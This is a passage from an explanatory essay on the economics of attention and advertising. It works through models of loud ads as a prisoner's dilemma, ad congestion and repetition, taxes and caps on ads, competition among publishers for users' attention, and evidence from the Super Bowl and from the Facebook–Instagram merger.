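All these examples assume that loudness works well enough to be worth choosing. In the first two-firm market, where total attention falls from 100 to 80 to 60 as each firm goes loud, a loud ad must draw more than about 1.67 times the attention of a quiet one. Below that, quiet is the dominant strategy and there is no prisoner's dilemma. In the contest, the equivalent condition is how much spending helps a firm win the prize. Corchón gives a version that represents this with an exponent, and halving the exponent halves what each firm spends. Attention must also bring in sales, and whether it does is an empirical question.

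The rivals must also compete for the same users' attention. If the insurer and the studio advertise to different users on different sites, a loud insurance ad takes nothing from the studio. The insurer bears all the damage to its own audience's attention and weighs that against what the ad gains. It may still choose a loud ad if users look at it when they would otherwise have read the article, but then the users and the publisher lose, which is an externality and not a dilemma between the advertisers.

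Firms that sell quite different things can compete for attention, as the insurer and the studio do. *Competition for attention in the Information (overload) Age* (Anderson and de Palma, 2012) models sellers who compete on price within their own industry but whose ads compete for attention with ads from other industries. In the model, when one industry becomes more profitable and advertises more, the other industries' share of the ads falls.

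Finally, loud advertising is a prisoner's dilemma only if it doesn't enlarge the market too much. Suppose loud ads attract people who would otherwise have ignored both firms, so that total attention rises from 100 to 120 with one loud ad and to 140 with two. A lone loud ad then gets 90 and its quiet rival 30, while two loud ads get 70 each. Being loud is still the dominant strategy, but when both firms are loud, each gets more than the 50 it would get if both were quiet. The firms therefore have no reason to agree to stay quiet, though users may object to the loud ads.

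Rival firms do not benefit when advertising grows their market only a little. Corchón allows the prize in a contest to increase with the contestants' efforts. If two rivals compete for a starting prize of $100, and the market grows by 50 cents for every dollar they spend, each firm spends $50, twice what it would spend if the market did not grow. The prize rises to $150, so each firm wins $75 and keeps $25 after paying for its advertising, the same as it would keep without growth. The rivals have competed away all of the growth. Advertising benefits the firms as a group only when each dollar spent adds more than a dollar to the market.

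The growth may also go to a rival. strategy+business' *How Ads for Big Brands Could Benefit Rivals Instead* describes research on American brewers which found that advertising in a closely fought market can raise interest in competing brands. Suppose an ad costs 10 and adds 14 to sales, shared equally between two brewers. The brewer that buys the ad pays 10 and gets 7 back, while its rival gets 7 for nothing. If both advertised, each would gain 4, but neither will, because each loses 3 on its own ad. This is also a prisoner's dilemma, but here each firm is tempted not to advertise, so there is too little advertising.

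Advertisers seem to have understood the importance of growth long before economists wrote these models. In *Competition and Combative Advertising*, Beard searched trade journals such as *Printers' Ink* and found that in the first half of the twentieth century, advertisers who preferred to avoid combat often reasoned in ways that suit an expanding market, where rivals can all grow together.

### Beer and soda at the Super Bowl

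The best real comparison comes from the Super Bowl, where Wesley Hartmann and Daniel Klapper measured the ads' effect on sales. Brands cannot choose how many people watch in each city, which depends largely on the teams playing. Hartmann and Klapper could therefore check whether sales later rose more in cities where more people had seen the ads.

Budweiser's owner had held exclusive rights to national beer commercials during the Super Bowl for over 20 years. *Super Bowl ads not profitable for competing brands, Stanford scholar says* (Stanford News, 2015) reports an estimate that the ads brought Budweiser an extra $96 million, a 172% return on what it spent. Soda brands had no such exclusivity, and when two major ones both advertised, Stanford scholar Hartmann said, they gained no profit to offset the cost.

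This looks very much like the difference between being the only loud advertiser and being one of two, but it isn't a full test. A dilemma also requires that a soda brand would do even worse if it withdrew than if it stayed, and the comparison of beer with soda does not show that. If a brand lost nothing by withdrawing, its advertising would just be a bad investment. The soda result also became less prominent between versions of the paper. Hartmann and Klapper (2015) reported in the summary of their working paper, *Super Bowl Ads*, that much of the revenue gain was lost when both brands advertised. The three main findings listed in the summary of the 2018 journal version do not include this result and are mostly about the link between brands and watching sport.

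### Models in which firms compete to be noticed

In the games above, the value of attention is fixed. In several economists' models, it depends on what firms charge or offer once people have noticed them, and advertisers do not always lose.

Prices can make an advertising contest better or worse for the firms. *A Theory of Combative Advertising* (Chen, Joshi and colleagues, 2006) studies ads that pull customers from one brand to another without adding any. If the ads leave people more attached to one brand, firms can charge more, and the advertising may raise every firm's profit. But ads can also make customers more willing to switch, which sets off a price war and leaves all the firms earning less. Only the second case is a prisoner's dilemma. In that case, Chen and colleagues find, a higher cost of advertising can raise every firm's profit, because firms advertise less and prices recover.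 In the plain Tullock contest, by contrast, doubling the cost of each unit of loudness leaves profits unchanged, because firms buy half as much and spend the same total.

*Advertising for attention in a consumer search model* (Haan and Moraga-González, 2011) assumes that shoppers first visit the firm whose advertising is most salient. When visiting a second shop is more trouble, being first is worth more, so firms advertise more. Higher search costs may therefore lower firms' profits, because they spend so much on being first, and may leave shoppers worse off too. Firms compete less intensely when their advertising costs differ, and total profits rise as the gap widens. The firms that attract attention more cheaply advertise more, charge less and earn more, so in this model a prominent ad can be a sign of a good offer.

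In *On the strategic use of attention grabbers*, Eliaz and Spiegler (2011) study sensational content instead of ads. In their model, two television channels compete for viewers who stay with their usual channel unless something on the other one catches their eye. A viewer who looks will switch only if the rival's programmes are better overall. A "pure attention grabber" is a programme that makes viewers look but adds nothing to their satisfaction.

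Suppose a good drama costs a channel as much as 30% of the audience is worth, and a sensational show that nobody much values costs 5%. In the equilibrium of the paper's simplest example, each channel chooses at random, showing only the drama 40% of the time, only the sensational show 10% of the time, and both 50% of the time. Showing only the sensational show saves money, and the channel keeps its viewers if its rival shows only the drama, because the drama doesn't catch their attention. A channel that shows both wins viewers from a rival that shows only the sensational show. Each option yields an average profit worth 20% of the audience, the same as if viewers paid full attention and both channels showed only the drama. The cost of the attention grabbers cancels out any gain the channels might have made from viewers' inattention.

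So the grabbers are a waste, as loud ads are in the dilemma, but they lead the viewers they attract to something better, because a channel in this model adds them only to the programmes viewers like best. This result may not carry over to intrusive ads. Viewers in the model lose nothing by ignoring a sensational show, whereas a user has to close a pop-up. Eliaz and Spiegler also warn that the model is too stylised to describe real media markets.

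Whether the loudest offer is also the best depends on how one firm's loudness affects the others. In *Competing for Attention*, Manzini and Mariotti (2014) first argued that if competitors can control how much attention they get, the showiest will be at least as good as the rest. In another version of the paper, they argue that salience is a better guide to quality when it has positive externalities, meaning that one competitor's salience also helps the others get noticed. A crowd around one market stall may draw attention to the stall next to it. An ad that covers half the screen makes other offers harder to notice, so users have little reason to take its size as a sign of quality.

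## How can a crowd of advertisers all lose by sending more?

In the games above, loud ads did harm by destroying attention. A large crowd of advertisers can lose even when users' attention doesn't fall, because each advertiser repeats its ad to stand out among everyone else's repeats. *Shouting to Be Heard in Advertising* compares this to a cocktail party, where people talk at a normal volume until the room gets noisy and then have to shout over one another.

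### How the contest works

The model has one user and a large crowd of advertisers. The user takes in a fixed number of ads, φ, which is their attention span. The advertisers send N ads in total, and each ad costs c to send. When N is larger than φ, there is congestion, and the user picks ads at random, so each ad has a φ/N chance of being seen.

Advertisers differ only in how much they stand to earn. Each has a rank θ from 0 (least profitable) to 1 (most profitable), and π(θ) is its expected profit if the user notices its ad, allowing for the chance that the user doesn't want the product. An advertiser earns nothing extra if the user notices its ad twice. The contest therefore resembles a lottery with many prizes in which each player can use only one. Sending more ads, like buying more tickets, improves an advertiser's own odds but worsens everyone else's.

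An advertiser that sends k ads fails only if the user misses all of them, so

chance of getting through = 1 − (1 − φ/N)^k

The last of the k ads makes a difference only if the user misses all the earlier ones and notices that one. It is worth sending if

π(θ) × (1 − φ/N)^(k−1) × φ/N > c

The left-hand side shrinks with every extra ad, so each advertiser stops somewhere, and the more profitable ones stop later. The weakest advertiser to take part, whose rank is θ₁, just breaks even on a single ad:

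π(θ₁) × φ/N = c

Each advertiser is too small to change N noticeably, so it treats the odds φ/N as given, even though the advertisers together determine those odds.

Some evidence supports the seemingly drastic assumption that φ is fixed. *Costly Advertising and Information Congestion* (Jinushi, 2023) cites a study by Riebe and Dawes in which people recalled on average 1.1 ads when there were three and 1.4 when there were nine. Tripling the ads raised the number recalled by only about a quarter. However, recalling an ad is a stricter test than noticing it, and an ad may influence someone who can't name it afterwards.

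### One market worked through

The main example in *Shouting to Be Heard* uses π = 20θ and c = 1. With this π, the most profitable advertiser earns 20 from getting through and a middling one earns 10. The model treats the crowd as continuous, with a total mass of 1, but 100 potential advertisers spread evenly along the θ scale are easier to picture.

The simplest way to solve the model is to work backwards, first choosing the weakest advertiser that takes part and then working out how much attention the user must be giving. If θ₁ is 0.2, that advertiser earns 4 from getting through, so it breaks even on an ad that costs 1 only if one ad in four gets through. At that rate, a second ad is worth sending for any advertiser that would earn more than 5.33 from getting through, a third for any that would earn more than 7.11, and so on up to a sixth, for any that would earn more than 16.86.

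Of the 100 advertisers, 80 therefore send at least one ad, 73 at least two, 64 at least three, 53 at least four, 37 at least five, and 16 send six. Together they send 323 ads (N ≈ 3.23). One in four gets through, so the user must be taking in about 81 (φ ≈ 0.81).

| Advertiser's rank (θ) | Profit from getting through | Ads sent | Chance of getting through | Profit after paying for ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
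| **0.2** | 4 | 1 | 25% | 0 |
| **0.3** | 6 | 2 | 44% | 0.6 |
| **0.5** | 10 | 4 | 68% | 2.8 |
| **0.8** | 16 | 5 | 76% | 7.2 |
| **1.0** | 20 | 6 | 82% | 10.4 |

The user misses three quarters of the ads, and many of the ads they do notice are wasted too. The 81 they notice come from only about 52 advertisers, so about 29 are repeats of something the user has already noticed.

Marketers have a rule of thumb that an ad must reach a consumer several times before a sale becomes likely, and estimates range from 3 to 16. On this account there is no single correct number, because how many ads are worth sending depends on how many everyone else sends. If the user noticed every ad, the advertiser ranked 0.8 would send one ad instead of five.

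Advertisers repeat their ads most when crowding is moderate. A second ad is pointless if nearly every ad gets through, but if hardly any do, only the most profitable advertisers find even one ad worth its cost, and a second adds too little to justify the expense. In this market, nobody would repeat an ad if crowding kept out all but the five or so most profitable of the 100 advertisers.

### Quiet and loud outcomes in the same market

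Working backwards also shows that two different values of θ₁ can lead to the same φ, so the same user and advertisers can reach either a quiet equilibrium or a loud one.

Jinushi gives a simple case in which all advertisers are identical, an ad costs a fifth of the profit from being noticed (say, 1 and 5), and the user can notice exactly one ad from each advertiser. If everyone sends one ad, the user notices them all and each advertiser keeps 4. A second ad would add cost but no profit, so nobody sends one.

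If everyone sends two ads, the user notices half of them. Each advertiser then has a three-in-four chance of getting through and makes an average profit of 1.75. An advertiser that went back to one ad would get through half the time and make 1.5, and one that sent three would make about 1.4. So nobody changes, although they would all more than double their profits if everyone sent one. Both outcomes are stable, because if a few advertisers stray from either one, they do best to return.

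This is an assurance game on a large scale, and the difficulty is getting from the loud outcome to the quiet one.

The market with unequal advertisers can behave in the same way. Keep π = 20θ and c = 1, but let the user take in about 101 ads instead of 81. In the quiet equilibrium, 95 advertisers send one ad each and the user notices them all. The advertiser ranked 0.8 keeps 15 and the one ranked 0.5 keeps 9. In the loud equilibrium, 85 advertisers send 302 ads, a third of which get through, and the same two advertisers keep about 8.9 and 4.0. The advertiser ranked 0.1 keeps 1 in the quiet equilibrium and cannot afford to take part in the loud one. (A third equilibrium lies between them, but it is unstable, so any small disturbance would move the market away from it.)

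*Shouting to Be Heard* proves that this pattern is general. When several equilibria exist for the same φ, those with more ads have fewer advertisers, and every active advertiser earns less in them. With more ads, each one is less likely to be noticed, so the weakest advertisers drop out, and the stronger ones send more than enough repeat ads to replace those lost.

When the user has room for only 81 ads, the quiet equilibrium disappears. Even if each advertiser sent only one ad, more would want to take part than the user has room for, and about one ad in seven would fail. That risk is enough to make the advertiser ranked 0.8 send a second ad. Others do the same, each ad's chance of success falls, and that advertiser ends up sending five. This is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, although each advertiser's best choice still depends on what the others do, as in the Tullock contest.

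### Why a higher cost can leave advertisers richer

If the cost of an ad rises from 1 to 4 in the market with room for 81, the weakest active advertiser, which earns 4 from being noticed, breaks even on a single ad if the user is certain to notice it. The same 80 advertisers send one ad each, and because the user has room for all 80, none of them has a reason to send a second.

| Advertiser's rank (θ) | Profit when an ad costs 1 | Profit when an ad costs 4 |
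|---|---|---|
| **0.2** | 0 | 0 |
| **0.3** | 0.6 | 2 |
| **0.5** | 2.8 | 6 |
| **0.8** | 7.2 | 12 |
| **1.0** | 10.4 | 16 |

Raising the cost of an ad from 1 to 4 leaves every active advertiser better off except the marginal one, which makes no profit either way, even if nobody returns the extra money to them. Their total bill hardly changes, since 323 ads at a cost of 1 come to 323 and 80 ads at a cost of 4 come to 320. At the lower cost, the advertiser ranked 0.8 spends 5 on five ads, of which an average of 1.25 get through. It therefore pays 4 for each ad that the user notices, and some of those are useless repeats. At the higher cost, it pays 4 for one ad that certainly gets through.

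A higher price left profits unchanged in the Tullock contest, where the prize was fixed. Here the higher cost enlarges the prize. The user now notices 80 different advertisers instead of 52, and the crowd's total profit rises from about 361 to 640. If the increase is a fee rather than a real expense, whoever collects it gets another 240.

*Shouting to Be Heard* guarantees the gain only if the user's attention span has room for one ad from every active advertiser, as a span of 81 ads does for 80 advertisers. Otherwise, a higher cost may or may not help everyone. The cost must also be about right. At 6 instead of 4, the advertiser ranked 0.3 would make nothing and ten of the 80 would drop out, leaving some of the user's attention unused.

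If an ad costs at least a quarter of what the most profitable advertiser would earn, no one sends two, and the market has only one equilibrium. In this example, the threshold is 5. The threshold is a quarter because a second ad is worth most when exactly half of all ads get through, and the chance that the first fails and the second succeeds is then one in four.

### Costs and caps that miss their target

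A higher cost can also remove the wrong ads. Jinushi describes a market in which 60 advertisers would each earn 100 from reaching the user and 40 would each earn 1.6. The user has room for 100 ads, each ad costs 0.9 to send, and no advertiser can send more than two. One ad from each advertiser would exactly fill the space, but the market may be stuck in a loud equilibrium where the 60 high-earning advertisers send two ads each and the other 40 send one each.

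Raising the cost to 1.6 drives out the poor advertisers, but the rich ones still send two ads each because an extra 0.7 per ad is small compared with the 100 they have at stake. Repeats then rise from 23% to 42% of the ads the user notices, and the number of different advertisers noticed falls from about 77 to 58. By the quarter rule, the cost would have to reach 25 to be sure of stopping the rich advertisers from sending a second ad, which is far above the cost that drives out the poor ones. No single change in the cost would therefore lead every advertiser to send exactly one ad.

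In Jinushi's remedy, a regulator raises the cost of sending an ad until nobody sends any, then lowers it in small steps. When the cost falls below 100, the rich advertisers return with one ad each. They have no reason to send more, because the user notices all 60. When it falls below 1.6, the poor advertisers return too, and the market reaches its quiet equilibrium. Jinushi concedes that this takes time, may need public money, and assumes that advertisers' profits stay the same throughout. It also seems unlikely that a regulator would shut down all advertising to carry out the plan. Jinushi (2024), a later version of the paper, takes the expense of such policies as a sign of how inefficient it is to send people ads they did not ask for.

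Jinushi also proposes paying for every advertiser's first ad. If there are enough advertisers, so many first ads arrive that a second has too little chance of success to be worth buying. Advertisers then stop sending repeats, but more than half of the ads go unread and the subsidy has to be permanent.

A cap on the number of ads per advertiser directly limits repetition. *Shouting to Be Heard* considers a cap that advertisers might agree on, a regulator might impose, or a spam filter might enforce by deleting duplicates. In the market with room for 81 ads, a cap of two would raise the share of ads that get through from 25% to about 48%. Around ten more advertisers could afford to take part, and even the most profitable one would keep 12.5 instead of 10.4.

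However, the most profitable advertisers do not always gain from a cap. Suppose a handful of advertisers would each earn 100 from getting through, a huge number would earn about 4, and each ad costs 1. Without a cap, each of the handful sends 12 ads, gets through 97% of the time and keeps about 85. A cap of two ads per advertiser frees some of the user's attention, but ordinary advertisers use it up by sending more ads, so each ad's chance of getting through stays at one in four. Each of the handful now gets through only 44% of the time and keeps about 42. A firm with an unusually valuable product may therefore have good reason to oppose a cap that most of its rivals would welcome.

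### Earlier models with one ad each

Two earlier models of crowded attention allowed each advertiser only one ad per user. In both, a charge works by determining which advertisers send ads to which users, since there are no repeat ads to remove.

Van Zandt (2004), in *Information Overload in a Network of Targeted Communication*, considers many users with different tastes. In a small example, a bicycle shop and a piano shop can each send an ad to a cyclist and to a pianist, and each user reads only one ad. A shop gains 10 if the user it suits reads its ad, and 3 if the other user does. If an ad costs 1, both shops send ads to both users, because even a half chance of gaining 3 is worth 1.5. Each shop then nets 4 from the user it suits and 0.5 from the other, for a total of 4.5.

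If a tax raises the cost to 2, neither shop sends an ad to the wrong user, so each is certain to reach the right one and keeps 8. Both shops gain even if the tax is never returned to them, because each gives up a poor prospect and no longer competes for a good one. Van Zandt finds that when ads are cheap to send, a tax benefits all the senders if they know enough about the users, or if the government returns the money to them in equal lump sums. In an earlier version, Van Zandt (2001) explains that a higher cost shifts the sorting of messages from users, who don't know what a message contains until they read it, to senders, who do. Most users, though not all, benefit from the higher cost.

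*Information Congestion* (Anderson and de Palma, 2003; final version 2009) returns to a single type of user but lets that user decide how much to read. Its examples are junk mail, spam and telephone sales. The user can't tell which letters are good before opening them, so they weigh the effort of opening one more against the average value of the letters that arrive.

In this model, a small tax on a congested medium drives out the least profitable senders. If their offers are also the least useful to the user, the average letter improves and the user opens more of them. If all offers are equally useful, the user reads as much as before and is no better or worse off. Without congestion, the best policy is a small subsidy, because senders ignore the benefit users get from their offers.

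A tax improves the odds for the senders who remain, but in this model the gain may be smaller than the tax. Suppose again that π = 20θ, each advertiser sends at most one ad at a cost of 1, and a user takes in 40 ads for every 100 potential advertisers. A tax of 1 cuts the number of ads from 89 to 80 and raises each ad's chance from 45% to 50%. The profit of the advertiser ranked 0.8 still falls from 6.2 to 6, and advertisers' total profit falls from about 356 to 320. The tax raises 80, so advertisers gain as a group only if they get the money back. When each advertiser could repeat its ad, a much larger increase in cost raised profits for all but the marginal advertiser, even without a refund, because the duplicates it removed were worth so little.

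According to Anderson and de Palma, a tax on senders cannot produce the best possible outcome by itself, because users ignore the profit their reading brings to senders and so read too little. The ideal policy would also pay users to read, but nothing would stop them from taking the money and throwing the messages away unread.

The same neglect affects people who opt out, for example by joining the American Do Not Call list, which blocks telephone sales calls. Suppose a user gains 3 from the offers, after subtracting the effort of dealing with them, but loses 5 from the nuisance of the ringing phone, while the callers earn 4. The user opts out, although the calls would produce a net gain of 2 for the user and callers combined. Anderson and de Palma conclude that too many people opt out, but that letting them choose is better than banning the calls, since those who don't opt out must be gaining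 from them.

### From repeated ads to intrusive ones

In *Shouting to Be Heard*, being louder means sending more copies of an ad, but most of the formats that annoy web users grab attention through their design. The paper suggests an extension in which k measures how well an ad captures attention rather than how many copies the advertiser sends. Advertisers with more to gain would then make more striking ads, others would have to match them, and spending caps or agreements might be desirable. The paper doesn't develop this version. One difficulty is that a charge per ad doesn't depend on the ad's design. An advertiser that must pay 4 per ad instead of 1, and still faces congestion, has even more reason to make each ad flash.

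The model also leaves out annoyance. Its user takes in φ ads whether N is 80 or 323, and never closes the page or stops looking. The paper conjectures, without proof, that its main results would still hold if φ fell as the number of ads rose. If that is right, a falling φ would make the loud equilibrium worse for advertisers than the figures above suggest, because they would be competing for less attention. Consumers in the model also forget each day's ads by the next day, so they never develop banner blindness.

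The advertisers also don't compete for the same sale. Noticing an insurer's ad doesn't make a user less likely to buy from the film studio, and there is only one insurer. *Shouting to Be Heard* suggests that rivalry within an industry would strengthen the case for costlier ads, because rivals that advertise less would also compete less fiercely. In the model of competing industries mentioned earlier, Anderson and de Palma find too much advertising overall, but the right share for each industry.

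Finally, the model takes the cost of an ad as given, like the price of a stamp. A letterbox has no owner who profits by limiting what comes through it, but a television channel or website sets its own prices and loses its audience if it carries too many ads. A publisher that had all of a user's attention to sell would have good reason to charge 4 instead of 1 in the example above, but less reason if the user divided that attention among several publishers.

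## In what sense is users' attention a commons?

A website looks more like a fenced field than a common pasture. Herdsmen on a common pasture cannot keep each other's animals out, but a publisher decides which ads appear on its pages, and it loses users if it shows too many. Competition should reduce the number of ads, because an annoyed user can switch to a rival that shows fewer.

This objection is right about some markets, depending on how users divide their time and how many ads they can take in.

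### Why competition might mean fewer ads

The usual economic model of ad-funded media, which Anderson and Coate published in 2005, assumes that each user visits only one publisher (single-homing). An advertiser who wants to reach that user has to buy from that publisher, whatever the others charge. Publishers therefore compete for users but not for advertisers, and one way to win users is to show fewer ads. Economists call this a competitive bottleneck.

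*See-saws, Swings, and Roundabouts in Media Markets* (Anderson and Peitz, 2013) analyzes a model of this kind with many publishers of different quality. Better publishers carry more ads, much as the maker of a better product charges a higher price, yet users still spend more time with those publishers. If all publishers are alike, each new entrant lowers the ad load of the others.

Goldstein and colleagues, who also measured the cost of annoying ads in experiments, make the comparison with prices explicit. In their model, a publisher offers content worth v to a user and shows ads that cost the user A in annoyance, which leaves a net benefit of u = v − A. Competition determines only how large u has to be. The publisher can provide it by showing fewer ads or by spending more on content, so it chooses A to maximise

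R(A) − c(u + A)

where R is its ad revenue and c is the cost of its content. It adds ads until the revenue from one more cent of annoyance only just covers the better content needed to make up for it.

Suppose R = 3A − A²/4 and c = v²/4, all in cents per visit. If users have nowhere better to go, their net benefit u can be zero. The publisher then shows ads that cause 3 cents' worth of annoyance, provides content worth 3 cents, and makes a profit of 4.5 cents. If rivals offer users a net benefit of 2 cents, the publisher matches them by cutting the annoyance to 2 cents and raising the value of the content to 4 cents, and its profit falls to 1 cent.

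Competition also affects which ads the publisher accepts. Since it can impose only so much annoyance on users, it prefers the ads that earn the most for each cent of annoyance. If a pop-up annoys users three times as much as a banner, its advertiser must pay three times as much to get it on the page. Goldstein and colleagues conclude that in a competitive ad market, every ad will sell for the same multiple of its cost to users. Advertisers would then pay for the annoyance they cause, so users' attention would not be a commons open to overuse.

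### The publisher with an old audience

Even in this model, some publishers run far too many ads for their own long-term survival. Users take time to leave, so a publisher can offer less than its rivals for a while and still have an audience. Goldstein and colleagues describe the change in its market share, x, with an equation that biologists use for population growth:

rate of change of x = λ(u − u*) × x(1 − x)

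Here u* is the net benefit that rivals offer, and λ measures how fast users respond to a difference in net benefit. A publisher grows slowly both when its share is tiny, because it has few users to recommend it, and when it has nearly the whole market, because few people are left to attract.

A publisher that inherited a large audience from a time of little competition therefore has little to gain from generosity. Better content would attract few new users, while each extra ad earns money from a very large audience. It starts with more ads and worse content than a newcomer would offer. As its users leave, it has less to gain from the extra ads and more people to win back, so it gradually improves until it matches its rivals. Its share then settles at

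x* = 1 + (r/λ) × π′(u*)/π(u*)

where r is the interest rate, π is the profit per user, and π′ (a negative number) is the rate at which that profit falls as the publisher offers users more. In the example above, with u* at 2 cents, π is 1 and π′ is −2. If r is 5% a year and λ is 0.2, the publisher ends up with half the market. If users respond half as fast, x* is zero, and the most profitable plan is to run the audience down to nothing.

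A newspaper site covered in pop-ups may be damaging its own reputation. That is bad for its readers, but it is not a tragedy of the commons, because the publisher itself loses the audience.

The model cannot represent a commons because ad revenue, R, depends only on the publisher's own ads. It also assumes that rivals always give users a better alternative. The Dorf on Law post describes the opposite happening with TiVo, a video recorder that people bought to skip commercials. As competing recorders multiplied, TiVo needed money and began inserting commercials before recorded programmes.

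### What users' attention adds

Many users multi-home, meaning they divide their time among several publishers. This alone does not overturn the usual result. If a viewer notices every ad, a television channel is still the only way to reach that viewer while they are watching it, and advertisers can avoid paying for the same viewer twice by running their ads on all channels at the same time.

The result changes when users also have a limited attention span, φ, as they did in the models of congestion. Anderson and Peitz (2019), in *Ad Clutter, Time Use, and Media Diversity*, combine the two assumptions. An ad on one site now makes the ads on every other site less likely to be noticed, and a publisher's revenue from a user is

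its share of all the ads the user sees × φ × the ad price

The ad price here is what the publisher's least keen advertiser would pay for an ad that the user is certain to notice.

Suppose a user visits five equal sites that carry four ads each, and notices ten of the 20 ads, or two per site. If one site increases its ads to eight, it has eight of the 24, and the user notices 3.3 of its ads and 1.7 on each of the other sites. If all five increase to eight, the user is shown 40 ads but still notices ten, or two per site.

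The sites end up earning less than they did at the start, because a site with more space to fill has to accept advertisers who pay less. Suppose an ad the user notices earns 10 cents on a site with four ads and 8 cents on a site with eight. The table shows one site's revenue from the user.

| | Other four sites carry 4 ads each | Other four sites carry 8 ads each |
|---|---|---|
| **Site carries 4 ads** | 20 cents | 11 cents |
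| **Site carries 8 ads** | 27 cents | 16 cents |

This is a prisoner's dilemma among publishers, with T = 27, R = 20, P = 16 and S = 11. It is also a commons, because each site controls its own pages but all five draw on the user's capacity to notice ten ads, which no site controls. If one company owned all five sites, it would show two ads on each, since more would only displace its own ads and lower the price. Anderson and Peitz show that congestion therefore cannot arise under a monopoly in their model.

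### Why small publishers carry more ads

A large publisher bears more of the congestion it causes than a small one, whose extra ads mostly crowd out other sites' ads. One version of Anderson and Peitz's 2013 model holds the user's time on each site fixed. Under that assumption, if a site with half of all the ads the user sees shows 10% more, it goes from 50 ads in every 100 to 55 in every 105, and its share rises by only about 5%. If a site with a twentieth of the ads does the same, it goes from 5 in 100 to 5.5 in 100.5, and its share rises by about 9.5%.

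Whether the extra ads are worth selling depends on how far the ad price has to fall. If selling 10% more ads means accepting a price 7% lower, the small site's revenue rises by about 2% and the large site's falls by about 3%. Each site keeps adding ads until

1 − its share of all ads seen = ε

where ε is the percentage by which the ad price falls when the site sells 1% more ads. The smaller the share, the further the site goes.

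In the full model, users also dislike ads and move their time to sites with fewer of them. Better sites still attract more time and carry fewer ads, which is the reverse of the result for single-homing users. The difference in ads widens the better sites' lead, so audiences are more unequal than content quality. Advertisers pay more per viewer on the larger sites. Anderson and Peitz point out that the price prediction agrees with a 1980 study by Fisher and colleagues, who found higher prices per viewer on programmes with more viewers, though the prediction about the number of ads has more mixed support.

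### What happens when another publisher enters

A new publisher reduces every existing publisher's share of the ads, so each of them bears less of the congestion and shows more ads. The table applies both models to the same simple market. All sites are alike, and the time a user spends on a site is proportional to the share of it that is not ads. A site filled with ads would have room for every advertiser, and the amount advertisers would pay falls linearly from 1 for the keenest to 0 for the least keen.

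| Number of sites | Share of each site given to ads if the user notices every ad | Share given to ads if the user sees more ads than they take in |
|---|---|---|
| **2** | 40% | 25% |
| **5** | 36% | 31% |
| **10** | 34% | 32% |

Competition reduces ads in the middle column and increases them in the last. The congested sites carry fewer ads throughout, because an extra ad on a congested site makes its other ads less likely to be noticed and so lowers the price of all of them. The sites still overuse attention compared with what they would choose together, though not compared with a market where attention is unlimited.

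When more advertisers enter the congested market, ad prices also fall and more ads are wasted, because users see more ads but take in no more than before. Some of the ads they do take in now come from advertisers with less to gain. In an extension of the model, users decide how much attention to give. They find the average ad less useful after entry, so they take in fewer ads, and the shared supply of attention shrinks.

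Users may still welcome the newcomer because they like variety. Anderson and Peitz prove that if all publishers are alike and there are at least two to begin with, users always gain more from the added variety than they lose from the extra ads.

Users can lose when the newcomers are much worse than the existing publishers. Suppose two good sites share the market, the user is congested throughout, and selling 1% more ads always lowers the ad price by 0.48%. Each site gives about 4% of its space to ads. Then five poor sites enter, with content a sixteenth as good. They fill a third of their space with ads, and the good sites raise their own share to about 17%. The user's benefit depends on each site's quality multiplied by the share of its space that is content, summed across all sites. If a good site's quality is 1, that sum falls from 1.92 to 1.88, although the newcomers take only 11% of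 the user's time.

Such losses need a large gap in quality, and the proof that they can occur is an example with such a gap. The published version of the paper, Anderson and Peitz (2023), keeps the conclusion that users are worse off after entry in some settings.

The results also depend on how many users are short of attention. If only a few are, entry reduces ads, as in the usual model. The model behind these results was built for television and radio, where an advertiser can time its ads so that nobody sees the same one twice. The 2013 paper suggests that websites could also avoid repeats by sharing cookies, the small files that identify a user's browser.

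### The see-saw

Changes in media markets tend to move users' and advertisers' welfare in opposite directions. Anderson and Peitz (2019), in *Media See-saws*, call this a see-saw and study it mainly for single-homing users who notice every ad.

When a publisher enters such a market, users see fewer ads, but advertisers have less space to buy and pay more for it. In the middle column of the table above, going from two sites to five cuts advertisers' net gain from each user by about a fifth. A merger usually does the reverse, because the merged publishers compete less for users and show more ads. A legal limit on ads helps users and hurts advertisers. Anderson and Peitz note that in several British merger cases in the early 2000s, the competition authority considered the effect on advertisers but not on the audience. An authority that ignores the audience may approve a merger because it makes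 ads cheaper, even though they are cheaper because viewers see more of them.

Congestion can reverse the see-saw, so that entry brings users more ads and advertisers lower prices, while a merger reduces clutter because the merged publisher bears more of the congestion its ads cause. Neither pattern always holds. If users pay subscriptions, publishers can compete for them on subscription price instead of the number of ads, and the interests of users and advertisers often coincide.

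They can also coincide when publishers choose how much to spend on content. Shekhar and Shopova, in *The Limits of Media See-Saws*, find that merged platforms charge advertisers less but also invest less in quality. Fewer people then use the platforms, so advertisers who gain a lot from each user can end up worse off despite the lower price. Martimort and Sand-Zantman (2025), in *Media Mergers in Nested Markets*, similarly find that when traditional media face new competitors but still compete mainly with each other, a merger harms both advertisers and viewers.

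### What the figures on ad loads show

American television fits the congestion model fairly well. The 2019 version of *Ad Clutter* cites Nielsen figures for 2009 and 2013 showing that broadcast networks, which had larger audiences on average, ran fewer minutes of commercials than cable networks. A typical household regularly watched 17.5 channels, so viewers were multi-homing. By 2018, after decades of growth in the number of channels, commercial time was at a record for almost every network group, and higher for groups with small audiences, according to a report by the bank UBS.

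John Hodulik, who wrote the UBS report, had the simpler explanation that networks with poor ratings add commercials to make up for lost revenue. The averages are consistent with both this explanation and the commons argument, but they are evidence against the claim that more competition always means fewer ads.

The American government's attempt to separate Facebook from Instagram, both owned by Meta, provides a more detailed test. The government's expert argued that the merger had increased ad load, while Meta's argued that a separation would increase it. *Digital Media Mergers* (Katz and Allcott, 2025), a working paper revised in January 2026, explains why either could be right in theory. Separate owners would compete harder for users, which favours fewer ads. But each would also ignore the effect of its ads on the other's ad prices, which favours more. A single owner takes that effect into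 account, like one company that owns the whole pasture.

Katz and Allcott used experiments to find out which force was stronger. When researchers paid people to leave Facebook for six weeks, only about 5% of the time they had spent there went to Instagram. In another study, Facebook users who had never been shown ads in their feeds spent 9.4% more time on the site than other users. So the two platforms compete only weakly for users, and ads drive few users away. In their simulations, separating the platforms therefore increases the number of ads on both. The increase is larger on Instagram, because more of its users also use Facebook. Users and Meta lose, and advertisers gain from lower prices, as in the congested version of the see-saw.

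Separately owned platforms might also waste attention by showing the same person the same campaign. Katz and Allcott bought ads for 15 products and showed some audiences one campaign and others two identical ones. Click-through rates were about 28% lower when the campaigns fully overlapped. In the simulations, this waste gives each separated platform another reason to add ads, because the extra ads go to people who are less likely to see the same campaign on the other platform.

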